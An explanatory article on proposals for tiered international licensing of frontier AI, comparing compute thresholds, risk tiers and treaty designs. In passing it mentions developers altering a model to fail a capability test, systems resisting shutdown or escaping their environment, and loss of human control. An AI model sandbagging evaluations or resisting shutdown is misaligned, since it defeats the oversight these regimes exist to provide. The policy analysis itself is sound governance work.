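# Tiered international licensing of frontier AI development

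## What a tiered licence is and what it would license

Tiered international licensing of frontier AI is a proposed form of regulation that would sort AI developers, or the systems they build, into ranked tiers. Developers could do work in the lower tiers with light duties, but would need official permission for work in the higher ones. States would agree on the tiers and the duties in each, so that a company could not escape its duties by moving its work to another country. Researchers, companies and legislators have published designs for parts of such a scheme since 2023, but no group of states has put one into force.

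Frontier AI here means general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. This is close to the definition in *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for approving AI models that borrows from the American certification of aircraft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) instead defines frontier models as those that took more computation to train than any before them and that may threaten national security. The two definitions mostly cover the same models, though Belfield's would miss a model that matched the leading ones with much less computation. Because the frontier keeps moving under either definition, a law needs a trigger, a measurable fact that places a developer, a training run or a model in a tier.

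### One training run under four rules

Take a company that plans to train a language model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 15 trillion tokens (the fragments into which developers cut text). The training run is the computation that sets those parameters. Its size, the training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Hence the usual approximation:

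C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For this company, C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

FLOP measures the total number of operations in a run, while FLOP/s measures how many a chip performs each second. Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand of them would need 19 weeks for this run, even at constant peak speed. So an authority has time to act during the run, and also before it, because the company chooses N and D in advance and can calculate C from them.

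The formula omits some of the computation used to develop a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage of training on broad data. The EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

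What the company must do before it switches on the chips depends on which of four rules applies. The rules differ in who can stop the run and when.

Under a duty of notification, a company tells the government about a planned training run and then goes ahead. The duty gives the government no new power to stop the run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which his successor revoked, imposed such a duty for training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

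Registration does not require the authority's consent, but it creates a standing record, and the activity is unlawful without an entry in it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a register for the most advanced models on a national market. Developers would disclose a model's size, its training data, the tests they ran and the risks they know of, but would not have to meet any standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model had a valid entry, so the authority could halt its deployment by suspending the entry. It could do this only after the model had been trained. A register also depends on enforcement. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, point to the American register of clinical trials, where almost 55% of a sample of trials broke the federal reporting rules and officials were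 reluctant to impose penalties.

Under a licence, a training run is unlawful until an authority approves it, and the authority can refuse, set conditions, or suspend the licence partway through. If the authority doesn't respond, the developer may not proceed. This requirement is a better test of whether a rule is a licence than the rule's name. Guha and colleagues observe that American pesticide "registration" involves an official weighing of costs and benefits before approval, which makes it a licence. Some rules fall in between. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and where a firm may proceed once such a deadline passes, it doesn't need explicit approval.

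Under a ban, the authority has no decision to make. The legislature or treaty has already prohibited the activity, so a company cannot apply for permission. When a ban covers all training above some amount of computation, that amount is called a compute cap.

A tiered scheme can, for example, require registration for moderately large training runs and a licence for larger ones, and perhaps set a cap above them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes proposals with one, two and three thresholds, some of which ban runs above the highest threshold.

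### What the permission is for

The licence described so far covers a training run. A licence could also cover the developer, the finished model, the model's release, or the chips and the data centre that holds them. The choice matters because each option leaves a company a different way to avoid the licence.

Licensing the developer is like licensing doctors or lawyers. A similar 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required dominant online platforms, including generative AI platforms, to have a licence to operate. This approach lets an authority examine a firm's management, security and record. But once the company in the example has its licence, it may start the run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a run ten times larger the next year, without anyone outside the company having reviewed either run.

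Some proposals would require permission for each training run. *Certified Safe* would require a developer to obtain a "Training Authorization" that specifies the model, the timetable, the expected growth in capability, and the safety and security measures. Belfield expects a duty to notify to grow over time into a similar approval, and compares it to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The weakness is that the authority would have to rely on a forecast, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Fine-tuning or access to software tools can then add abilities with a small fraction of the original computation. After another month of such improvements, the developer could have a system quite unlike the one in its application.

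An authority that licenses the finished model can test the actual system and control its use both inside and outside the company. But developers update models often, and Guha and colleagues ask when an update is substantial enough to require a new application. Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced a distinct model, and anything less a derivative of the old one. That figure is five-sixths of the computation in the example run, so a developer could have changed a model a great deal without it legally becoming a new one. The FDA has explored another approach for medical devices, in which the first approval covers a set of planned updates. A licence for the finished model also comes too late to prevent theft during training.

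A licence for release is the most familiar kind, since medicines and aircraft are licensed in roughly this way. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, treats it as the closer analogy to licensing in other high-risk activities but says it may not be enough. Thieves can take a model before its release. Companies also use models internally, and let crowdworkers test them, well before release. In the example, the company might never release its model. It could use the model to write software and sell that software without ever having to apply for a licence. *Certified Safe* includes this kind of internal use in the first implementation challenge it lists. This gap in coverage also widens as models improve, because a more capable model is worth more to the company that keeps it.

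Microsoft has called for licences for the data centres that host large models as well as for the models. Chips are physical objects, and Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of their supply chain. But licensing a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are being used for. Serving a popular model to its users can, over time, take far more computation than training it did, so heavy chip use doesn't prove that a training run is under way. A developer could therefore carry out an undeclared run in a licensed data centre. Belfield describes one remedy, in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to chips at random, on the theory that a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

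Most serious designs combine several of these. In a memorandum on American law, the legal research institute LawAI described a full regime with separate licences for hardware, for creating models and for disseminating them. If an authority could license only two things, the training run and the finished model would probably be the strongest pair. Of the five licences, only a run licence lets the authority review a particular project before the model exists. The authority has to base that decision on a forecast about the model, which it can correct when it licenses the finished model. Licensing release alone looks like the weakest choice for a scheme about development, because a developer can avoid it by not releasing the model.

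### Why designers prefer several tiers

The simplest scheme would set one threshold and require a licence above it. But governments want a threshold for two purposes, to see what developers are building and to decide what to permit, and these call for different levels. In 2023, Hadfield and her co-authors proposed requiring registration just beyond GPT-4, then the largest model, because governments could no longer see what developers were building past that level. They did not claim that danger began there. But a threshold for permission should depend on where danger begins. A single low threshold would make many harmless projects wait for approval. With a single high one, the authority would first hear of a developer when that developer applied for its most dangerous run.

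A lower tier that requires developers to register gives governments earlier warning with little burden, which matters because abilities can appear abruptly as training runs grow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early models scored near zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no partial credit. Even if they are right, a government that had followed the smaller runs would be better placed to judge the next licence application.

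The other argument for tiers is that a single set of duties would be either too heavy for low-risk products or too light for high-risk ones. The FDA requires every maker of medical devices to register and to report deaths and serious injuries. Devices in the lowest risk class, such as bandages, face only general controls, while riskier ones, such as pacemakers, can need approval before sale and a factory inspection.

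Every extra tier adds a boundary, though, and firms design around boundaries. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones that fell just under the limit. A developer could trim a training run in the same way or, as Guha and colleagues warn, alter a model so that it fails a test for a capability it still has. They also note that avoidance sometimes gives the regulator what it wanted. A company that stays out of a higher tier by training a weaker model has reduced the risk, unlike one that hides a strong model.

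Boundaries also go out of date. By the estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match the example model after 18 months with a quarter of the computation, 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, although the original run was well above it. A scheme with four boundaries needs four numbers revised instead of one, and each revision changes who needs permission and gives somebody a reason to object.

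The case is therefore strong for two tiers, one that lets the authority see what is being developed and one that requires its permission. The case for each additional tier is weaker. A further tier is worth having only if it carries different requirements, such as constant monitoring or an outside inspection, because otherwise it just adds another boundary to dispute.

### What would make a scheme international

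A country could do all of this alone, but Scholefield and colleagues list reasons researchers give for an agreement between states: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably need several governments; the harms would cross borders; and competing states may neglect safety.

An international scheme would need more than similar national laws. States would need common tiers, because otherwise a training run that required a licence in one country could require only a form in another. They would also need common minimum duties, though any state could set stricter ones. Without these, two countries could use the same tiers while one granted a licence to any developer that paid a fee and signed a form. Someone outside the national authority would also have to check its decisions, because a government that wants its own company to win has a strong incentive to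 approve that company's application.

This last element is the hardest to get states to accept, and the designs differ most over it. Belfield proposes that an international agency harmonise and monitor the national systems, and that only states with a certified system be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Scholefield and colleagues would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development when the risks were unacceptable. In both designs, national regulators could still handle ordinary applications.

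As of 2026, no scheme with these three elements is in force. Most existing international instruments are voluntary commitments or statements of broad principle. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024 is a treaty, but it does not sort training runs into tiers or require licences for them.

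## Proposals that rank systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published one of the more detailed sets of tiers in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). A month later, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gave a slightly different version. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, is one of the institute's founders, but he describes the essay as his own opinion, compatible with the institute's official position.

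Both versions start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They suggest reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and treating autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties. They argue that a system lacking one of the three still needs people to direct it, work outside its speciality or catch its mistakes, while a system with all three could replace people and would be hard for them to control.

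### Three properties and a compute limit

A system has strong autonomy if it can perform many-step tasks, or take complex real-world actions, without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope of application, succeeds at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 meets this definition, unlike a self-driving car. A system has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, qualifies, but GPT-4 does not.

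A system's risk tier, from RT-0 to RT-3, is the number of strong properties it has. The fifth tier, RT-4, depends on computation instead and begins above 10^27 FLOP for training or 10^20 FLOP/s for inference (running a trained model). The training limit is about 28 times the example run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. By Aguirre's rough figures, a thousand Nvidia H100 chips supply 10^18 FLOP/s, so the inference limit corresponds to about 100,000 of them. A cluster that fast would reach the training limit in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days.

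The duties rise with the tier. In the table, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property.

| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training (both versions) | Duty before deployment (institute) | Duty before deployment (essay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | No strong property | None | None | None |
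| RT-1 | One strong property | None | Safety audits by national authorities, including simulated attacks | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Two strong properties | Registration with the developer's national authority | National approval of a company assessment that bounds the risk of major harm | Safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits, with national approval |
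| RT-3 | All three | National approval of a safety and security plan | National certification of a formal verification, covering control, security and a permanent off-switch | Safety case that bounds the risk of major harm and covers control, security, a permanent off-switch and alignment with human values |
| RT-4 | More than 10^27 FLOP for training or 10^20 FLOP/s for inference | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms | Prohibited on the same terms |

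A developer would need a licence to deploy a model from RT-2 upward and a licence to train one from RT-3 upward. The training licence would come only from the country with jurisdiction over the developer, while the deployment licence would have to come from every country where people can use the system. A country with no developers of its own could therefore keep a system out of its market but could not stop it from being trained elsewhere.

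### Where the two versions differ

The Future of Life Institute's RT-3 requires mathematical proof that people can control the system, including proof that it will never resist being turned off. Aguirre writes that such proofs are now possible for quite short programs and simple properties, so the requirement would effectively ban large neural networks at this tier until the methods improve a great deal. The version of RT-3 in Aguirre's essay asks for a safety case, which can rest on tests and probabilities, so a developer would at least have something to submit. But it also requires alignment with human values, which may be no easier to demonstrate than control.

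The institute and the essay define RT-4 differently, and the word "also" in the essay's version could matter. The institute's RT-4 covers any system that uses more than the stated compute, while the essay's covers "any model that also exceeds" either limit. If a model could only forecast the weather but was trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the institute would prohibit it, even though it has only one of the three properties and would otherwise fall in RT-1. In the essay, "also" could mean that a model must have all three properties and exceed a limit, which would leave the weather model in RT-1, or it could introduce a further test that applies to every model. The body of the essay supports the second reading, because Aguirre asks governments to limit the total compute behind any AI model's output, but a treaty would have to state which reading applies.

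Aguirre also gives a rule for counting training compute, which the institute's table lacks. His total includes data preparation and fine-tuning. For a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained on a larger one's output, the total also includes the larger model's training, so a developer couldn't get under the cap by training a huge model and releasing only a small one distilled from it.

His rule for inference is less clear. He defines the rate as the computation used to produce an output divided by the time since the previous output, then approximates it by the speed of the whole cluster. The two figures are roughly equal when one system works on one problem, but they could differ enormously for a chatbot with millions of separate users. A modest but popular model might therefore exceed the limit only because the whole cluster's speed is counted.

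### Placing real systems

The Future of Life Institute classifies three systems as examples. AlphaFold is better than any human at its task but is neither general nor autonomous, so it has one of the three properties and belongs in RT-1. GPT-3 was very general but inaccurate and poor at reasoning, so it also belongs in RT-1. OpenAI's o3, then newly announced, was general and could answer doctoral-level science questions, so it had two of the properties and belongs in RT-2.

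The examples in the definitions imply a few more placements, some of them odd. GPT-4 is in RT-1 with GPT-3. MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and Atari games, is listed as both general and intelligent, so it would be in RT-2 with o3. A full game of Go is arguably a many-step task that MuZero completes without oversight. If so, MuZero has all three properties and would need formal verification. The institute surely doesn't intend that, but under its definition of autonomy, many-step tasks are enough to qualify a system, wherever they take place.

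Companies use the leading agentic models of 2026 to carry out whole software projects. Such a model can plan the work, write and run code, and correct errors for hours with little supervision, which fits the definition of strong autonomy. It is also general, since it can draft contracts, analyse data and use unfamiliar software from written instructions. If o3 qualified as intelligent, it is hard to deny that this model does too. It plausibly meets all three conditions and belongs in RT-3, although a critic could object that engineers still review its work, or that it keeps what it learns about a new task only until the session ends. In RT-3, its developer would have needed approval before training began.

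No one can determine from public information whether the model belongs in RT-4, because leading developers don't disclose the training compute or inference rates of their newest models. In March 2025 Aguirre described 10^27 FLOP as more than anyone had yet used to train a model. Outsiders can estimate whether a later model has exceeded that amount, but a legal prohibition can't rest on such estimates. To address this, he proposes a separate reporting duty for models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. Developers would at first report good-faith estimates every quarter and eventually attach cryptographic proof of the totals to each output. An authority with those reports could apply the RT-4 test.

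### Can an authority measure three yes-or-no properties?

The definitions depend on words such as "significant" and "many-step", and small differences in reliability can decide whether a system counts as autonomous. Aguirre notes that errors multiply over a long task. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 20 steps without error about 54% of the time (0.97^20) and 100 steps only about 5% of the time. At 99% per step, these figures are 82% and 37%. Neither version specifies how long a task must be or how often the model must succeed. An authority in one country might test the 97% model on 20-step tasks and call it autonomous, while an authority in another country that used 100-step tasks would not. The same model would then be in different tiers in the two countries.

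Better tests would help rank systems. The AI Safety Newsletter describes a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and others that offers a quantifiable definition of AGI and a way to measure how far current systems fall short of it. But a score alone doesn't determine where to set a licensing threshold, and researchers disagree about what to measure. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that AGI has no single stable meaning and that people use overlapping evidence to defend opposite claims about its arrival.

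Aguirre concedes that sharp lines are hard to draw here and that no existing definition would get everyone to agree on whether AGI exists. He therefore bases the outright prohibition on compute, which is easier to count. He would have groups of companies work with government agencies and nonprofits to develop standards for the related terms in his liability rules. The companies would then help write the definitions that determine their own duties. A treaty could instead set common tests and pass marks, although states would have to revise them as models changed.

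The duties at RT-2 and RT-3 also begin before training, so they depend on a forecast of the model's properties, as any licence for a training run does. A company that expected two strong properties could register, start its run and end up with a model that has all three, without having sought approval. Neither version specifies what should happen to that model. An obvious fix is to require approval whenever a run has a reasonable chance of producing all three properties, but this would probably cover every large run for general-purpose frontier models.

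### Does the count track danger?

The main weakness of counting how many of the three properties a system has is that a dangerous narrow system can score lower than a safer general one. If a model could redesign viruses as well as the best virologists but could do nothing else, and acted only when a person gave it a task, it would score one, the same as AlphaFold. Its developer would have no duty before training and, in the essay's version, perhaps none before deployment. A general office assistant with expert-level writing and analysis would score two and need national approval, though it may be far less dangerous if misused. The compute limit wouldn't cover the biological tool either, because narrow systems can take far less computation than frontier models. By Aguirre's figure, AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4.

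Aguirre accepts the point in a note, writing that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, and that some risky uses should trigger more scrutiny. Elsewhere he suggests forbidding some kinds of development outright, such as self-replicating systems. These exceptions are sensible, but they change the scheme. Someone would have to keep a list of dangerous subjects and decide how capable a model must be in each before it moves up, and the count would no longer set the tier for systems covered by the list. The institute's version has no such exception.

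The equal weights are also hard to defend. An autonomous system that is expert at hacking but can do nothing else scores two, and so does a general expert model that only answers questions. A mistake by the hacking system could spread before anyone noticed, while a person has to act on the general model's answers. Aguirre seems to think autonomy matters most. He warns in a later paper, quoted in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), that AI will take power from people as it becomes more intelligent, general "and especially autonomous".

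His best defence is that the tiers mainly address loss of control. Counting the properties works reasonably well for that, since a system with all three would be harder to stop than a system with one. But the institute claims that potential harm also rises with the tiers, and the virus tool is a counterexample, because people can do great harm with a system they fully control. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers by expected harm instead, which would rank the virus tool more sensibly if somebody could estimate the harm.

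### When a user adds autonomy

Suppose a company releases a general, expert-level model that only answers questions, and an authority places it in RT-2. A user then writes a short program that feeds each answer back to the model as a new instruction and connects it to a web browser and a bank account. The combined system now arguably has autonomy as well as generality and intelligence. The model has already been trained, so RT-3's requirement for approval before training comes too late, and neither version makes clear whether the user or the developer is responsible for the deployment duties.

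The two definitions of autonomy lead to different results here. The Future of Life Institute asks whether a system "is able to perform" many-step tasks. The essay adds "or can easily be made to perform", which would let an authority test the model together with agent software already on the market. Days before the institute put o3 in RT-2, OpenAI had launched Deep Research, which used a version of o3 to carry out many-step research online. Under the essay's wording, o3 may have belonged in RT-3 from the start.

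Aguirre would have authorities assume that people will remove any removable guardrail from a widely available model, and the same assumption could apply to limits on autonomy. This assumption matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the model afterward. He admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that users can't easily make autonomous. Possible remedies include weakening a model's ability to plan, or training it to avoid questions about what to do. If those fail, almost every general model with expert-level abilities would move to RT-3, leaving few frontier models in RT-2. For leading developers, the three-part count would then depend only on whether their model was both general and expert.

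### From American action to an international agency

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give an example of how governments could implement the compute limits. The example begins with the United States alone. The executive branch cites national security and asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The government also presses other countries that host AI development to do the same, and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.

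Within about a year, the proposal would require American companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP in a government database, and makers of AI hardware to build in controls that let an outside party permit or refuse large computations. The United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement creating an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Operators of large clusters would report their computation to both the agency and their own governments. Members would restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that stay out, and could receive technical help in managing their own systems.

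In the last stage, the hardware reports directly to the agency. The agency and the member states agree on compute limits, which become law in each member state. The agency can raise the limits if that seems safe or lower them as algorithms improve. Aguirre acknowledges that if improvement continues at about the pace described earlier, a compute limit would not stay useful for very long.

The hardest step is the agreement with China. The threat to lift the pause gives China a reason to cooperate only if its government fears an unrestricted American programme more than it values its own. Aguirre thinks both governments must first decide for themselves not to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The sequence also provides much less for the lower tiers than for the cap. The agency would help set compute limits, while common standards for models below those limits "may be developed"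 in parallel. National authorities would still decide whether a model was autonomous, general or intelligent, and Aguirre mentions international review of their safety cases only as a possibility.

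## Proposals that rank training runs by compute

Aguirre uses compute only to define his top tier. Most other proposals for international agreements use it to define all of their tiers, so an authority could assign a training run to a tier by calculating its compute before it starts, without judging whether the model will be autonomous or intelligent. Critics dispute how well compute indicates danger, and even its supporters mostly treat it as a first filter.

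The lowest thresholds in these proposals range from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 100,000. A training run that one proposal would forbid to everybody can fall below the lowest threshold in another.

### Licences from 10^25 FLOP

The design closest to an ordinary licensing law comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, calls first for measures to stop anyone from building superintelligence, then for a stable system of international oversight, and finally for research on powerful AI that people can control. ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three licences that a national regulator would issue.

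Under ControlAI's proposal, a developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. The operator of a data centre or cloud service would need a compute licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application didn't make the model significantly more capable. The licences cover three different activities and there is only one threshold for training runs, although ControlAI calls the system three-tiered.

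Together, the two compute limits prevent a developer from finishing a licensable run at a single unlicensed data centre in any useful time. A data centre just under 10^17 FLOP/s, which is about 320 of the A100 chips in the earlier example, would need a little over three years at peak speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. A developer could split the run among ten such sites and finish in 116 days if its software could coordinate them, and the regulator would then depend on the training licence alone.

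ControlAI's brief sets no compute cap but would prohibit some kinds of AI at any scale: systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, lack a safety case, can escape their environment, or improve other AI systems. A company could therefore hold a valid licence for a training run and still break the law by producing a prohibited system. Read literally, the American version of the brief forbids a system unless its developer *cannot* make a safety case, which is surely a drafting error.

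### When the upper band offers no licence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP, including runs that ControlAI would license. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 20 times the treaty's limit. By 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

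MIRI proposes what it calls monitoring for training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ban's threshold, but this works as a licence. Before such a run, the developer would report its code, data and estimated compute to an international technical body, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run on site. The technical body could examine the model at chosen checkpoints and pause the run if the findings alarmed it. It could also authorise some specialised runs, such as narrow medical ones, but MIRI describes no similar route for a general-purpose model above the ban's threshold.

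A separate ban on further training of an existing model starts at 10^23 FLOP. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that is about 42 billion tokens by the formula C ≈ 6ND, compared with the 15 trillion in the example company's original run. The lower limit stops developers from greatly improving a strong existing model.

MIRI also proposes that states move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025 and are about as many as a well-funded university laboratory has. At Aguirre's rough figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, they would need about two years at peak speed to reach the ban's threshold, but only a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. The hardware rule would therefore help enforce the ban much more than it would help detect runs in the band below it.

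Some older proposals would reserve the upper band for a single international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues report the following figures. Miotti and Akash Wasil would regulate runs from 10^21 FLOP and leave anything above 10^24 to a multinational consortium. Bilge, in a separate draft treaty, would reserve runs above 10^23 for a joint laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10^25, including the laboratory's own. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest requiring companies to hold a licence from 10^24. The campaign group PauseAI proposes 10^25, with the number of parameters and any expectation that the model will be more capable than GPT-4 as additional criteria.

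### Thresholds at the top of the frontier

Belfield proposes an initial threshold of 10^26 FLOP that would rise so that it continues to affect only a small number of systems. He expects a few companies to each do one or two runs of this size a year, and argues that compliance would cost little compared with the run itself.

His proposed law would grow in four phases, all applying to the same large runs. The first adds a risk assessment to the duty to notify, as a step towards the approval of runs. The second moves from security reports to stricter security standards because, by his account in 2024, no company could reliably keep out organised cybercriminals. The third adds usage reports and audits at large data centres. The fourth adds a "release gate", where a regulator reviews independent tests and decides whether the company may deploy the model. Governments could enforce these rules by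 denying large numbers of advanced chips to companies that refuse oversight.

Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation, a Geneva-based policy organisation, would set a similar or higher threshold for different reasons. His *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) proposes binding international rules only for systems that exceed a threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and also show capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". He takes the idea from banking, where regulators after 2008 agreed on shared standards for the few banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. For all other systems, states would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and incident reports, and otherwise make their own rules. He ties the binding rules to a promise of wider access to AI.

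The capability condition makes this hard to use as a licence for training, because the authority would again have to rely on a forecast. The wording also creates a problem when one company releases a model far beyond the state of the art and a rival matches it six months later. The rival's model is just as dangerous, but it no longer exceeds the state of the art. Stauffacher wants equally capable systems to carry the same obligations whoever builds them, so a treaty would need to measure capability against a fixed standard.

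### Designs that leave the number open

Scholefield and colleagues do not specify a compute threshold for their proposed treaty. National AI safety institutes would choose the threshold, decide how to calculate it and add other measures if compute proved inadequate. The institutes would test models above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. Unless the institutes were convinced that a model posed no unacceptable risk, the states would have to make its developer pause. This falls a little short of a licence as defined earlier, because the treaty does not clearly require approval before a run begins. The treaty covers military as well as civilian models and has no exemption for an international laboratory.

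Another set of draft rules sets two compute thresholds, Frontier and Horizon, but doesn't give a figure for either. State or international inspectors must oversee any run that passes the Frontier threshold. They can pause it at any time if the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, though the developer may appeal. A fixed share of the run's compute goes to oversight, so the developer can't leave too little for testing. The rules forbid runs above the Horizon threshold unless a supermajority of an expert board finds the safety case convincing and the representatives of all the parties agree.

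These rules count compute much more strictly than the others. A run's total includes the compute used to train the base model that a developer fine-tunes and any model that may have generated some of the training data, along with the compute for everything that went into those models, back to September 2021. If the example company had trained on text from a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, its total would rise from 3.6 × 10^25 to 5.6 × 10^25. This prevents developers from lowering a run's total by moving compute into earlier models. But recent web pages include text written by chatbots, and developers usually can't tell which chatbots wrote it, so a developer who trains on those pages might never be able to calculate the total.

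### The example run under each design

The table applies the designs to the run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with only that computation in the total.

| Design | Thresholds for training (FLOP) | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Regulation above 10^21; one international consortium only above 10^24 | Forbidden to the company |
| MIRI | Joint US and Chinese approval above 10^22; ban above 10^24, or above 10^23 for post-training | Forbidden, at 36 times the limit |
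| Bilge | One international laboratory only above 10^23; ban above 2.5 × 10^25 | Forbidden to everyone |
| Trager and colleagues | Licence above 10^24 | Needs a licence |
| ControlAI | Licence above 10^25 | Needs a training licence, and a compute licence for the data centre |
| PauseAI | Regulation above 10^25, with tests of parameters and expected capability | Depends on safety evaluations |
| Belfield | Notification above 10^26, growing into possible approval | No duty for the run |
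| Stauffacher | Binding rules above a figure between 10^26 and 10^27, if capability is also far beyond the state of the art | National rules only |
| Scholefield and colleagues | One threshold, which safety institutes would set | Audits and a possible pause, if above the threshold |
| Frontier and Horizon rules | Oversight above Frontier; ban by default above Horizon | Free, overseen or forbidden, depending on the figures |

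If the company trained the same model on 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the run would pass 10^26 FLOP and come under Belfield's scheme. It would need the same licences as the smaller run under ControlAI's scheme, and would still be forbidden under MIRI's.

### How the thresholds would move

At the rate of algorithmic progress given earlier, an authority would have to halve its threshold every nine months to hold capability constant. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. If they met only once a year, the largest permitted run would gain about 150% in effective compute between meetings. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months, which would hold the gain to about 17%. Few legislatures or treaty conferences could work that fast, so most proposals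 give the job to a smaller body. ControlAI would use a board, and Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel on AI review the threshold on a fixed schedule. There are precedents in the EU's AI Act, which leaves revisions to the AI Office, and Biden's executive order, which left them to the Secretary of Commerce.

MIRI's proposal has the fastest emergency procedure. Its technical body would test new models to check whether the limits were still low enough, and could update the limits unless the United States or China vetoed the change. The body's director-general could also change a key threshold alone for up to thirty days, after which both countries would have to approve the change. Such a change could interrupt the 19-week example run, but thirty days is shorter than the run, so the two governments would have to agree quickly on whether the company could continue.

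The Frontier and Horizon thresholds would rise slightly every calendar day on a published schedule, and would fall when a neutral board of experts voted that a new discovery had made training more efficient. The daily rise is meant to avoid the sudden jump in capability that could follow if a pause ended all at once. If the rise were 0.1% a day, a Horizon threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the compute of the example run after about six months, so the company would only have to wait.

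But the votes to lower the threshold could easily fall behind. The threshold rises 0.1% a day, or 44% a year, and better algorithms make the same amount of compute about 2.5 times as effective each year, so without any votes the effective limit would grow about 3.6 times a year. The votes depend on the board hearing about discoveries. A company that finds a way to train with half the compute already has a good commercial reason to keep it secret, and these rules would add another, since disclosure would lower the company's own limit. The board would probably hear about published improvements promptly but find out late about the most valuable private ones.

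Belfield's threshold rises for a different reason. He intends it to cover only the largest runs, and he thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030. A threshold still at 10^26 would then cover runs 2,000 times smaller than the largest. MIRI, by contrast, expects its limits to need tightening as methods improve. If both schemes were in force for five years, their thresholds could end up much further apart.

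### What each design is meant to prevent

The proposals go in opposite directions because they differ on where the danger lies. MIRI fears that someone will build a superhuman system that nobody can control. An authority could not correct that mistake afterwards, so MIRI sets the limit far below the largest runs to date, none of which has caused a catastrophe. That margin would shrink as training became more efficient. If efficiency doubled every nine months, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's example run in a little under four years. MIRI would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, faster chips and ways to spread a run across many sites. If such research continued in secret, even this ban would probably become less effective over time.

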